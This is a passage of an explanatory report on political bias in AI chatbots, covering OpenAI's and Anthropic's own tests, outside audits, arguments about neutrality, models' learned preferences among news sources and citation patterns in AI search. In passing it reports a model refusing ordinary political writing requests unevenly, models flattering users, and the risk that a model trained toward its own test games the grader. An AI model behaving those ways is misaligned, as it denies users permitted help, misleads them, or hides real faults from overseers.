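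- **Political refusals:** declining a political request without a valid reason.

The grader combined these into a score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even OpenAI staff's example answers scored above zero. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed most of their bias on charged ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, uneven coverage and escalation.

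In OpenAI's test, charged liberal prompts made answers more biased than charged conservative prompts did. This can be consistent with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models move much further for a conservative asker, because OpenAI measured how biased the answers were, not how far they moved. If a model starts slightly left of centre, a push to the left takes it further from neutrality, while a push to the right first brings it closer, so the larger movement can end in the less biased answer. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's liberal prompts are more heated, since they are not exact mirror images of the conservative ones.

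OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that the company reported in mid-2025, that could be up to 250,000 answers a day. The total includes recipes, code and homework, and OpenAI does not say what share of responses were political. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US Claude conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, based on 250,000 conversations from one week. If the same share of ChatGPT responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 0.17% of political ones, or about one in 575.

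That rate is still tiny compared with the results of outside studies. Readers in the 2025 survey saw a slant in o3's answers on most topics. The denominator therefore explains only part of the difference, and the rest must come from the questions and from where OpenAI set the threshold for "signs of bias". OpenAI needs a threshold because its own example answers score above zero, but it has not published one. The score also does not indicate the direction of bias, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT leans left.

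OpenAI left web search out of the 500-prompt test because separate systems find and select the sources. The test therefore doesn't measure political bias that comes from the pages ChatGPT retrieves.

### How Anthropic compares paired answers

Anthropic's test uses paired prompts. One might ask for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an essay defending Republican policy. The November 2025 version has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes, analysis and questions about the model's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would fail if one party got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. The grader also recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views.

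| Model | Ran with a system prompt? | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

The differences in the middle column make the scores harder to compare. Anthropic used system prompts where companies had published them, and acknowledges that these can appreciably change the result. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt, which may explain some of the five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

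A model can be even-handed and still give very one-sided answers. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, yet both treated the two sides alike about 95% of the time. One-sided answers are reasonable when a user has asked for a persuasive essay. But a model could also flatter Democrats and Republicans equally and still get a high score. OpenAI's test would count some of this flattery as "user escalation".

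To check its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models score some of the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness in 92% of cases. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two graders disagreed most over Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer merely said that the issue was complex, while Sonnet 4.5, given the same written instructions, did not. This disagreement over whether evasion counts as equal treatment affects the comparison, because evasion is a common way for a chatbot to appear neutral.

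Anthropic's scores have since risen. It reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, and 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in its midterms post of 14 October. If the test still had 1,350 pairs, going from 95% to 99% would cut the number of failed pairs from about 68 to about 14. But The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the October result on the Anthropic pages it checked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as only slightly more even-handed than Opus 5, so most of the gain since Opus 4.7 probably came before Opus 5.5.

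The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, also wrote 36 pairs of its own. Two judges from outside Anthropic rated the smaller 5.5 models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the margins of error run from 82% to 100%, so the true rate could be 99% or 90%. The site found a clearer imbalance in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which refused to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in one.

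### How a company test and an outside audit can both be right

A chatbot that writes equally good speeches for and against the electoral college, but answers "Yes" when asked whether to abolish it, would do very well on paired requests for speeches. It would score to the left on a questionnaire and in the Washington Post's test. A chatbot that always lists both sides, but refuses to write the speech for keeping the college, would do well on the Post's test and badly on the paired requests. These results can differ without any of them being mistaken, because the tests measure different behavior.

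Grok seems to resemble the first chatbot. Grok 4 was even-handed on 96% of Anthropic's pairs, while a later version usually took a single side in the Post's test. The versions and settings differed, but a model that argues wholeheartedly for whatever the user requests would produce both results. Gemini did well on both tests.

The meaning of a refusal depends on the test. Anthropic recorded refusals in only 3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses, but when Brookings gave the same model multiple-choice political quizzes, it repeatedly declined to pick an answer or said that it had chosen arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. Anthropic's rules discourage giving political opinions, so a model that follows them will write essays for both sides but resist choosing answers in a quiz. An auditor who treats each refusal as a failure would penalise Claude for following those rules.

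Tests can also differ in the version of the product they examine. Anthropic included the system prompt from its app, while the Post supplied its own short one through an API. This difference may explain why outside audits disagree about Gab's Arya. Arya leaned left in the Post's test, but the finished chatbot that Brookings used gave conservative answers to almost every question and scored at the far right of Pew's scale. Brookings attributes the conservative answers to fine-tuning. But if most of Arya's conservatism came from Gab's system prompt, the Post's setup might have removed it. Running both tests on the same version of Arya, with and without Gab's prompt, would show whether the prompt explains the disagreement.

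Anthropic found that only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude asked whom or what to vote for, and that people more often wanted information such as a candidate's position. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations touched on politics on Election Day. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where few voters know the candidates or the arguments. Tests that ask for persuasive essays about healthcare are therefore a poor guide to how a model handles the requests that might matter most. A better test would include obscure local contests and follow the conversation for several turns, since Anthropic's scores cover only a single reply.

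### When a company writes, runs and grades its own test

The companies train and test their models against the same definitions of good behaviour, so a model is likely to score well even if the definition is flawed. OpenAI wants its evaluation to reflect real use so that it can "test and train" its models on it. A model trained toward a test can learn to give answers that the grader scores highly without becoming fairer in ways the grader does not check.

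A grader can also share the faults of the model it grades. If GPT-5 has learned to treat left-leaning wording as neutral, it will use that wording and then grade it as neutral. Agreement between GPT-5 and Claude is only partly reassuring, because both lean left on questionnaires and may miss the same bias. Anthropic points out that human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise, less often than the models did. But some of the human disagreement may be real political disagreement about what is fair, which a more consistent grader would hide.

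The Brookings researchers object that outsiders cannot tell how the companies developed their tests, whether a developer could game them, or whether anyone has audited them. This criticism applies much more strongly to OpenAI, which has released neither its 500 prompts nor its full grading instructions. Anthropic published its prompt pairs and grader instructions, and ranked two competitors above its own models in its main results. The risk of publishing the pairs is that any developer can now train on them.

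Academic researchers have shown how to deal with some of these problems. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven open models judged countries by the same legal standards. The researchers wrote scenarios in which one country attacks or mistreats another, then swapped only the countries' names. A model might call an action a "security operation" when one country carried it out and an "invasion" when the other did. A Claude model compared the answers. None of the seven tested models was a Claude model, so it never judged its own family. A second model rescored every pair, and two people independently checked 50 of the pairs.

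The most useful part of the design is its baseline. Two long answers always differ somewhat, even when politics plays no part, so Abboud and colleagues also ran the same scenarios with invented countries and with pairs that had no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. On a scale from 0 to 15, all seven models treated countries in conflict or tension more unevenly than these controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. A similar baseline would make Anthropic's percentages easier to interpret. If a model passed 99% of political pairs and also 99% of pairs about rival football clubs, its failures on the political pairs would probably have little to do with politics.

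For US politics, an outside group could combine these methods by writing new pairs after each model's release, using the real product, and having both Democrats and Republicans grade a sample. Anthropic says it is working with three outside organisations, including a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle expression. That is useful, but reviewing the models' behaviour is different from having outsiders do the grading.

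### Is neutrality possible?

All these tests assume that a neutral answer exists, or at least that some answers are closer to neutral than others. Schaul reports that many scholars think political neutrality is impossible, because even a middle position is a position and tends to help whoever is already stronger. For example, the electoral college stays unless a constitutional amendment abolishes it, so an answer that gives both sides equal weight and leaves a reader undecided helps the side that wants to keep it.

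Equal weight is only one possible standard of neutrality. A chatbot could also give each view space in proportion to its public support, which would favour abolishing the Electoral College, since most Americans prefer a national popular vote. It could instead follow the evidence, but evidence cannot determine how much the standing of small states should matter. Andrew Hall, who helped to run the reader survey, told Schaul that answering most political questions means taking the facts and then adding values. Whichever standard a company adopts, someone can fairly complain that another would have treated them better.

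Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI accepted much of this in a June 2025 study that Brookings summarises, but argued that companies can still approximate neutrality. They suggested refusing some political questions, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, or labelling biased answers. Refusing avoids a slanted answer but would frustrate someone who wanted the arguments. Gemini, for example, consistently refused to answer Brookings' quiz questions on the ground that it had no political beliefs. Presenting all reasonable viewpoints brings back the original problem, because someone at the company must decide which viewpoints are reasonable.

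The strongest reply to the argument that neutrality is impossible defines neutrality as applying the same rules to each side. No answer can affect every cause equally, but a company can check whether its model applies the same standard of evidence to both parties, describes both in terms they accept and gives both equally thorough help. Even without perfect neutrality, a careful summary of a dispute is fairer than a one-sided answer. Readers can tell the difference, and in the survey both parties preferred answers they considered unslanted. Hall proposed to the Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies measure these perceptions and adjust their models accordingly, although readers may not notice what an answer omits.

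Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan objects on different grounds, telling Schaul that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about" and that the harm an answer may do to vulnerable people matters more. A company that agreed would sometimes have to give up balance, and would need to defend its idea of harm to people who reject it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in 2023 to make the default as neutral as possible and let users personalise the rest, since "neutral" means different things to different people. That would spare the company some of these judgements, but a chatbot that adopts each user's politics may stop telling people what the other side thinks.

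### When balance becomes false balance

In the Post's test, Gemini gave both sides on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. This is defensible under Google's rule, because primary sources can't settle what a country ought to do. But the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force against another state's territory, and few people in either US party favour wars of conquest. An answer that gives both sides equal space without mentioning the law or public opinion could make the question look far more open than it is.

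Anthropic's rule gives a different result. It calls for multiple perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and the near-universal opposition to conquest comes close to a moral consensus. OpenAI's exception for clear violations of human rights might give the same result, because a war to seize another people's resources involves killing them for gain. Both rules avoid false balance here, but only by letting the company or its model decide that a moral question is settled. Many people on each side of the debates over abortion and the death penalty also believe that the moral question is settled.

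Conquest is also a current political issue. In January 2025, Donald Trump declined to rule out military force to gain control of Greenland or the Panama Canal. A chatbot asked about those places should report the arguments Trump and others have made, because leaving them out would hide part of a live dispute. It should also say that seizing the territory by force would be illegal and that most Americans oppose it, because omitting those facts would create a false balance. The Post's 30-word limit left Gemini little room for them, so one short answer is weak evidence of how Gemini handles the subject in normal use.

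## Which sources a model trusts before it searches

In 2025, xAI told Grok which kinds of sources to ignore or doubt. Most chatbots have no such instructions, but their models may still treat a claim credited to Reuters differently from the same claim credited to an unknown website. This tendency to favour information because of its named source is called source preference. It comes from training, so the model has it before it searches. Source preference matters for political answers because news outlets have political leanings, and a model that favours some newspapers may pass on more of the arguments those newspapers make.

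### How a preference forms without a list

Training text contains many remarks about publishers. Encyclopaedias describe Reuters as an international news agency and the National Enquirer as a supermarket tabloid, reporters credit rivals with scoops, and critics accuse outlets of making things up. By learning to predict such passages, a base model comes to associate each outlet's name with the words that tend to surround it. When a user later asks which of two reports is more reliable, those associations can make one answer more likely, even if nobody at the company that trained the model has an opinion about either outlet.

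To test this, researchers have to separate the effect of a source's name from the quality of its reporting. A model that picks a Reuters article over one from a tabloid may just have picked the better article, so researchers usually keep the text fixed and change only the name on it.

### The same news under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 fairly small models from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. ChatGPT wrote 25 pairs of short news articles, each pair reporting the same event, such as a concert that ended early because of rain. The researchers put a different outlet's name on each article, told the model to act as a news editor, and asked which article it would publish based on journalistic standards. They compared 60 outlets in pairs, with 20 each from the left, centre and right, and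 controlled for any habit of picking the first article.

A model that ignored the outlets' names would choose each outlet about half the time. Khan and colleagues measured the spread of the actual percentages by their standard deviation, which would be about 29 points for a model that always followed one fixed ranking of the 60 outlets. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini scored 18 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B scored 21, so the name often decided the choice. When the researchers left out the articles and asked only which of two outlets had higher standards, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 29, which indicates an almost perfectly consistent ranking. For some models, the two tests also ranked the outlets quite differently, so a model's stated preferences don't reliably predict how it will choose between articles.

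Larger models generally had stronger preferences. Models with strong preferences ranked the outlets in much the same order, regardless of which company made the model. Post-training can greatly change how strong these preferences are. Two models built on the same Llama base but post-trained differently scored 19 and 4.

An outlet's web address or social media handle usually affected a model's preference much as the outlet's name did, provided it resembled the name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the name, but in only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this, for example by using a handle that looks like a newspaper's name.

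The preferences also depended on the subject, often sensibly. When models chose papers for a university reading list, those labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of comparisons on health and 19% on computer vision. Preferences among news outlets varied less by subject, perhaps because most outlets cover everything.

The researchers then tested the models on real news articles from AllSides, a website that groups coverage of each event by political leaning. For each of 3,855 events, the models chose between a left, a centre and a right article. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially, and most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, articles from right-leaning outlets did better under a left-leaning or centrist name. The names increased the skew against right-leaning articles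 but do not seem to explain all of it. A chatbot that recommends mostly left-leaning articles may therefore be responding to the outlets' reputations as well as the politics of the text.

Another version of the prompt included an instruction to set aside preconceptions about outlets and judge only the quality of the article. This did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it. Instructions to focus on something specific worked much better. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to focus on price raised how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%.

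It remains unclear exactly where the preferences come from. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high. The number of documents therefore does not explain the ranking, but their content still could, because a document that accuses Fox News of violating journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises it.

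### Which kind of source wins when facts conflict

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts to remove the politics and histories that come with real outlets. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, such as a woman's nationality. One table might be attributed to the civil registry of an invented town and the other to a made-up newspaper, a named individual or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to choose one of the two answers. The researchers used 7,440 such conflicts and presented each in both orders.

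A model may find one answer more likely whoever supplies it, so the researchers compared its choices with and without named sources:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 65% when A comes from a government agency and the other answer comes from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

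All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one without. In their combined ranking, government agencies came first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

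Nothing in the tables settled the question, but most models usually picked an answer even when "unanswerable" was an option. When the researchers asked outright which source was more credible, models usually stated the same preference they had shown in their choices, only more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they reversed it.

Repetition overturned the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users, and presented the users' claim in three ways:

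| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One table that named two users | 6 points | Government agency |
| Two identical tables from different users | 34 points | Social media users |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points | Social media user |

The models responded almost as strongly when the same person repeated a claim as when a second person agreed with it, though only the second person's agreement can be evidence. Putting a second user's name above the same table made little difference. The models responded mostly to how often the text appeared. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

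An instruction to consider credibility and disregard repetition reduced its effect, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answers with and without repeated tables, and added an instruction to consider credibility. This combination cut the effect of repetition by nearly 80%, and the model kept most of its original preferences. Without such training, a chatbot might favor a false claim over a more reliable source if someone spreads the claim across many pages and the chatbot's search returns several copies.

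Ranking government sources first makes sense for the facts in this experiment, because a civil registry is the best place to find out someone's nationality. That ranking would make less sense for a ministry's claim that its own policy had worked. Schuster and colleagues caution that lobbyists can capture institutions and that individuals can be more credible than the official view. Their models also chose between short tables without step-by-step reasoning, so a current chatbot that reasons about conflicting reports may handle them differently.

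### Finding the preference inside a network

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) looked for the part of a network where an outlet's name affects the model's judgement of credibility. The researchers showed screenshots of news articles to vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, six articles on mundane subjects such as a reservoir repair, and the names of eight outlets. The researchers asked the model whether each page was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

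When the researchers changed only the name at the top of the page, the odds went from about 550 to 1 for "yes" under the New York Times to nearly 100 to 1 for "no" under the National Enquirer. The logo also had a strong effect when they removed the outlet's written name.

The model passes its input through a stack of 28 layers. To find which ones matter, Liao and Cao ran the model on a Daily Mail page and a National Enquirer page with the same article and layout. They copied the internal activity at one layer from the Daily Mail run into the Enquirer run, and measured how far the answer about the Enquirer moved toward the answer about the Daily Mail. Copying had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers. The effect appeared sharply at layer 19 and was complete in the last layers, so the judgement seems to form about two-thirds of the way through. They found the effect at the same relative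 depth in InternVL3, a model from another family.

Knowing the location lets researchers alter the preference directly. Liao and Cao adjusted the internal activity of the next layer and cut the gap between trusted and distrusted outlets by 41%, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to how well an article was sourced. The adjustment also worked, though less strongly, on seven outlets they had not used to find it.

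They also tested whether good sourcing could make the model believe an article published under a name it distrusted. They wrote each article in two versions with the same facts, one citing named sources and public records, the other using anonymous sources and sensational wording. The model still judged the poorly sourced version credible under a trusted name and the well-sourced version not credible under a distrusted one. The name affected its judgment about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. Across seven models, this ratio ranged from 0.4 to 3.4, and it was above 1 in five of them.

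Liao and Cao call this deference to the source over the evidence, but the wording of their question probably contributed to the result. They asked about the news source, and one badly sourced article does not make a newspaper untrustworthy. When they asked instead whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, the model's answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the source's name.

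A single sentence telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect of the outlet's name by 89%. This seems to contradict Khan and colleagues, whose instruction had little effect. The difference may be due to the material, because Liao and Cao's two versions differed sharply in their sourcing, which the model could still use when it ignored the name. The AllSides articles were all published journalism on the same event, and their differences in quality were probably harder to detect. The models and tasks also differed, so only a test of both instructions on the same articles could settle the question.

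### Asking models to rate news outlets

Liao and Cao compared their model's ranking of the eight outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. The rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With only eight outlets, the margin of error runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The choice of outlets also made agreement easier, since four were highly regarded and four were tabloids. Within the tabloids, the model made a clear mistake by placing the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, the reverse of their order on the website.

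The match is much weaker across thousands of outlets. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, but no articles. The models had to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they had no knowledge of it. Yang and Menczer compared these ratings with a list that combines ratings from six sources, including professional fact-checkers.

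On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.50 on average, and with one another's at 0.79. GPT-4o's ratings correlated most closely with the experts', at 0.55. Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones made more errors, such as rating a site they had failed to identify.

Yang and Menczer then tested the models for political bias on 2,683 sites, which they classed as left- or right-leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. They subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's, so a positive score meant the model rated the site more highly than the experts did. Left-leaning sites had significantly higher scores than right-leaning ones for seven of the nine models, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini.

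This method accounts for experts rating the left-leaning sites higher on average, but it can register a political tilt when a model only exaggerates the differences between the experts' ratings. For example, if experts give one left-leaning site 0.8 and one right-leaning site 0.4, and a model gives them 0.9 and 0.3, the method registers a tilt to the left even though the ranking is the same. The result also depends on the experts' ratings being fair to both sides, which some conservatives dispute.

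Giving a model a political identity in the prompt easily changed its ratings. When told that they identified as Republicans, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites relative to the experts, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when given a Democratic identity. An independent identity brought every model's ratings closer to the experts' than they were by default, and the number of models with a significant tilt to the left fell from seven to four. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might therefore change which outlets it treats as reliable, though Yang and Menczer assigned the identity to the model, not the user.

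### Evidence or surface wording?

A model given only a web address has to rate the site from memory. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of news sites' home pages to see whether they would judge the content instead. The researchers compared the models' verdicts on 2,286 English-language sites with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

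The models correctly flagged between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each wrongly rejected about a third. The models made this error most often with right-leaning sites, while they tended to rate centrist and left-leaning sites too highly.

Loru and colleagues found that the models did only slightly worse when given a site's address without its home page. On F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, Google's Gemini scored 0.86 with the home page and 0.78 with only the address. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Much of the models' performance could therefore come from what they had learned about a site's reputation.

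The models also listed the words on each page that influenced their verdict. For unreliable sites these included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", and for reliable ones "local news". Right-leaning terms appeared almost exclusively with unreliable sites. Loru and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate some conservative vocabulary with misinformation because the two often appear together in training text, and then reject legitimate conservative journalism that uses similar words.

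That would explain the errors, but the evidence is indirect. The words a model lists as its reasons may not be what produced its verdict. A home page also offers little evidence of accuracy, since it is mostly headlines and may not show things NewsGuard considers, such as a site's corrections policy. A stronger test would be to rewrite the same accurate report in each side's vocabulary and check whether the rating changes. Liao and Cao did something similar with two versions of each article, but the versions differed in both sourcing and sensational wording, so their model may have responded to either.

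Ordinary readers were not better judges. In a smaller test, 50 people in Rome and a set of Gemini-based programs judged Italian news sites by the same procedure, reading the home page and up to two articles. On the 27 sites that both groups could assess, people's verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. The Gemini programs caught every unreliable site but also rejected many reliable ones. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first, but after that the programs gave more weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, while people gave more weight to its tone and writing.

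### When a source's name is good evidence

A reader who cannot check a claim has good reason to consider who made it. Suppose two outlets disagree about which of two candidates won a county. The first outlet is right about such questions 95% of the time and the second 80%, and their errors are independent. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The odds are therefore nearly 5 to 1 in favour of the first outlet. A model that ignored the outlets' names could not use this information.

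The same calculation shows how relying on names can go wrong. If the second outlet is right 94% of the time, the odds favoring the first fall to about 1.2 to 1, but a model that always sides with the higher-ranked outlet ignores how close they are. Independent confirmation should also change the odds. If a third outlet with an 80% record backs the second, the odds fall from nearly 5 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. If the second outlet merely publishes its claim twice, they should not change. The models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment did not distinguish independent confirmation from repetition.

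A source's reputation for accuracy is least useful for the parts of a political question that facts can't settle. A newspaper that reports election results correctly has earned trust on whether a state has changed its voting law, but that record is no reason to trust it as much on whether small states deserve extra weight in the electoral college. If a model favours the newspaper's articles on both questions, the arguments it selects will have a political slant, even if the newspaper's reporting is accurate.

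Reputations also go out of date. If a newspaper changes owners or dismisses its fact-checkers after a model's training text was collected, the model will still associate its name with the old standards. The training text also contains little about new and local outlets, so a model may trust a famous newspaper's mistaken account of a council vote over the only accurate one, published by a small-town site.

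### Why rival companies' models agree

Models from rival companies give outlets similar credibility ratings. In Yang and Menczer's study, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.88 with those of Meta's largest Llama model and at 0.77 with those of OpenAI's own o1-mini.

Skill at recognising reliable outlets can't fully explain why the models agree with each other, because they should then agree with the experts too. If the experts' ratings were exactly right and each model made its own independent errors, two models that each correlated at 0.50 with the experts would correlate at only about 0.25 with each other (0.50 × 0.50). The actual average correlation between models is 0.79, so they share a good deal that is missing from the experts' ratings. Some of this could be real knowledge that the experts lack, but some is shared error. For example, five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the website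 of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

Yang and Menczer think the likely cause is that the companies train on much of the same text. Ceron and colleagues found a similar mix of political positions even in collections with few pages in common, which makes this explanation plausible. If it is right, the ranking could have arisen without any company choosing it for political reasons. A company that knows about the tilt can still change it, since post-training and instructions both affect which sources a model prefers.

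Because of this agreement, a second chatbot is a poor check on the first one's choice of sources. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's rating of a newspaper may get the same rating from Gemini, based on much the same text, and mistake it for independent confirmation. A publisher that loses favour with one editor or library can usually find another with different tastes, but a poor reputation in the shared training text could lower its rating in every major chatbot, and there is no published list it could ask to have corrected.

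## How the search layer chooses what the model reads and cites

A model's preferences among sources can only affect a search answer if pages from those sources reach the model. Which pages reach it depends on a search engine, which another company may run, and on publishers, who can keep their pages out of the search engine.

### From question to citation

The model first turns the user's message into one or more search queries. If it searches for the electoral college's problems but not for its benefits, the results will lean toward abolition before any ranking takes place. The company that trained the model controls this step, though the user's wording and the memory feature also influence it.

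The queries go to an index, which is a stored collection of web pages. Programs called crawlers gather these pages by visiting websites automatically. Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. OpenAI runs one crawler to collect training text (GPTBot), another for search (OAI-SearchBot) and a third to open pages in response to a user's request (ChatGPT-User). A newspaper can therefore refuse to supply training text and still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

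A ranker then puts the matching pages in order. Traditional rankers consider how well a page fits the query, how many other sites link to it, and signs of the publisher's expertise. Counting links favors long-established outlets, whatever their politics, over new and local ones. Some chatbots depend on search engines whose rankings Google and Microsoft control. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, note that Gemini depends on Google and ChatGPT probably relies on Bing, while Grok reports using no outside provider.

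The model typically sees a title, a web address and a short excerpt for each search result, and chooses which pages to open. Because it has so little text to judge by, the preferences it learned in training probably affect its choice considerably.

A model cites only some of the search results it receives. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), Hagar gave six current models the same ten search results per question. The three Claude models cited between 6.4 and 7.3 of the ten on average, and the three OpenAI models between 2.6 and 3.1, so an outlet that a Claude model lists fifth would often get no link from an OpenAI model. Links also don't show every source a model used. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report for the Global Disinformation Index, which tracks disinformation sites, found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced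 citations. The researchers had to read the text of its answers to work out which sources it had used.

### AI search compared with Google and Bing

Zhang and colleagues compared six AI search products (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode) with ordinary Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries. Most were trending US search terms from the summer of 2025 and questions related to them, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora.

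The AI products cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the first page of Google or Bing results had 10.3. Of all the websites, 38% appeared in both, 37% only in AI answers and 25% only in Google or Bing. Even Google's own products differed from one another in at least 30% of their websites. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rewritten queries cause much of the difference. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers and Gemini in 38%, so those answers had no sources to compare.

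The team took each site's political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). All eight services' citations leaned left on average. Since Google and Bing also leaned left, at least some of the lean in AI search may come from the underlying search engines. Gemini cited strongly left-leaning sites most often, with 6.4% of its rated citations scoring below −5.

Zhang and colleagues call Grok the least neutral of the AI products because only 16% of its answers had sites whose political ratings averaged exactly zero. This is a strange test of neutrality because an answer that pairs a far-left site with a far-right one can pass, while an answer with one source rated −0.1 fails.

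Their credibility scores are also hard to interpret. Bing scored highest and Gemini lowest, with four of the other AI products between Bing and Google. But 37% of Bing's rated citations went to just two domains, bing.com and cambridge.org, and 41% of Gemini's went to Wikipedia, which the raters gave a middling score. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether either service finds good journalism. The queries are another limitation, because 27% were about arts and entertainment and 17% about sport.

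### Which news outlets AI search cites

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examines the sources cited in answers to real users' questions. The users typed their questions into a website where they could compare answers from two AI search models side by side and choose the better one. Between March and May 2025, 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity produced 366,087 citations on the site, 9% of them to news outlets. Yang classified the outlets by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links more on Twitter.

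| Company | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | Share of the 20 most cited outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 28.5% |

OpenAI's models relied on very few outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. Most citations from all three companies went to outlets in the centre, but Yang defines the centre broadly enough to include the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian. Someone who considers those outlets liberal would see a much larger lean than the table shows.

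Most of the questions were not about politics, and many citations went to sites such as TechRadar. The political lean in the citations remained when Yang used a statistical model to account for the type of question, the country and the length of the answer. In 1,534 comparisons, neither the politics nor the quality of the cited outlets had a detectable effect on which answer users preferred. A company that trains its model on these preferences would therefore get no signal to correct a lean in its sources.

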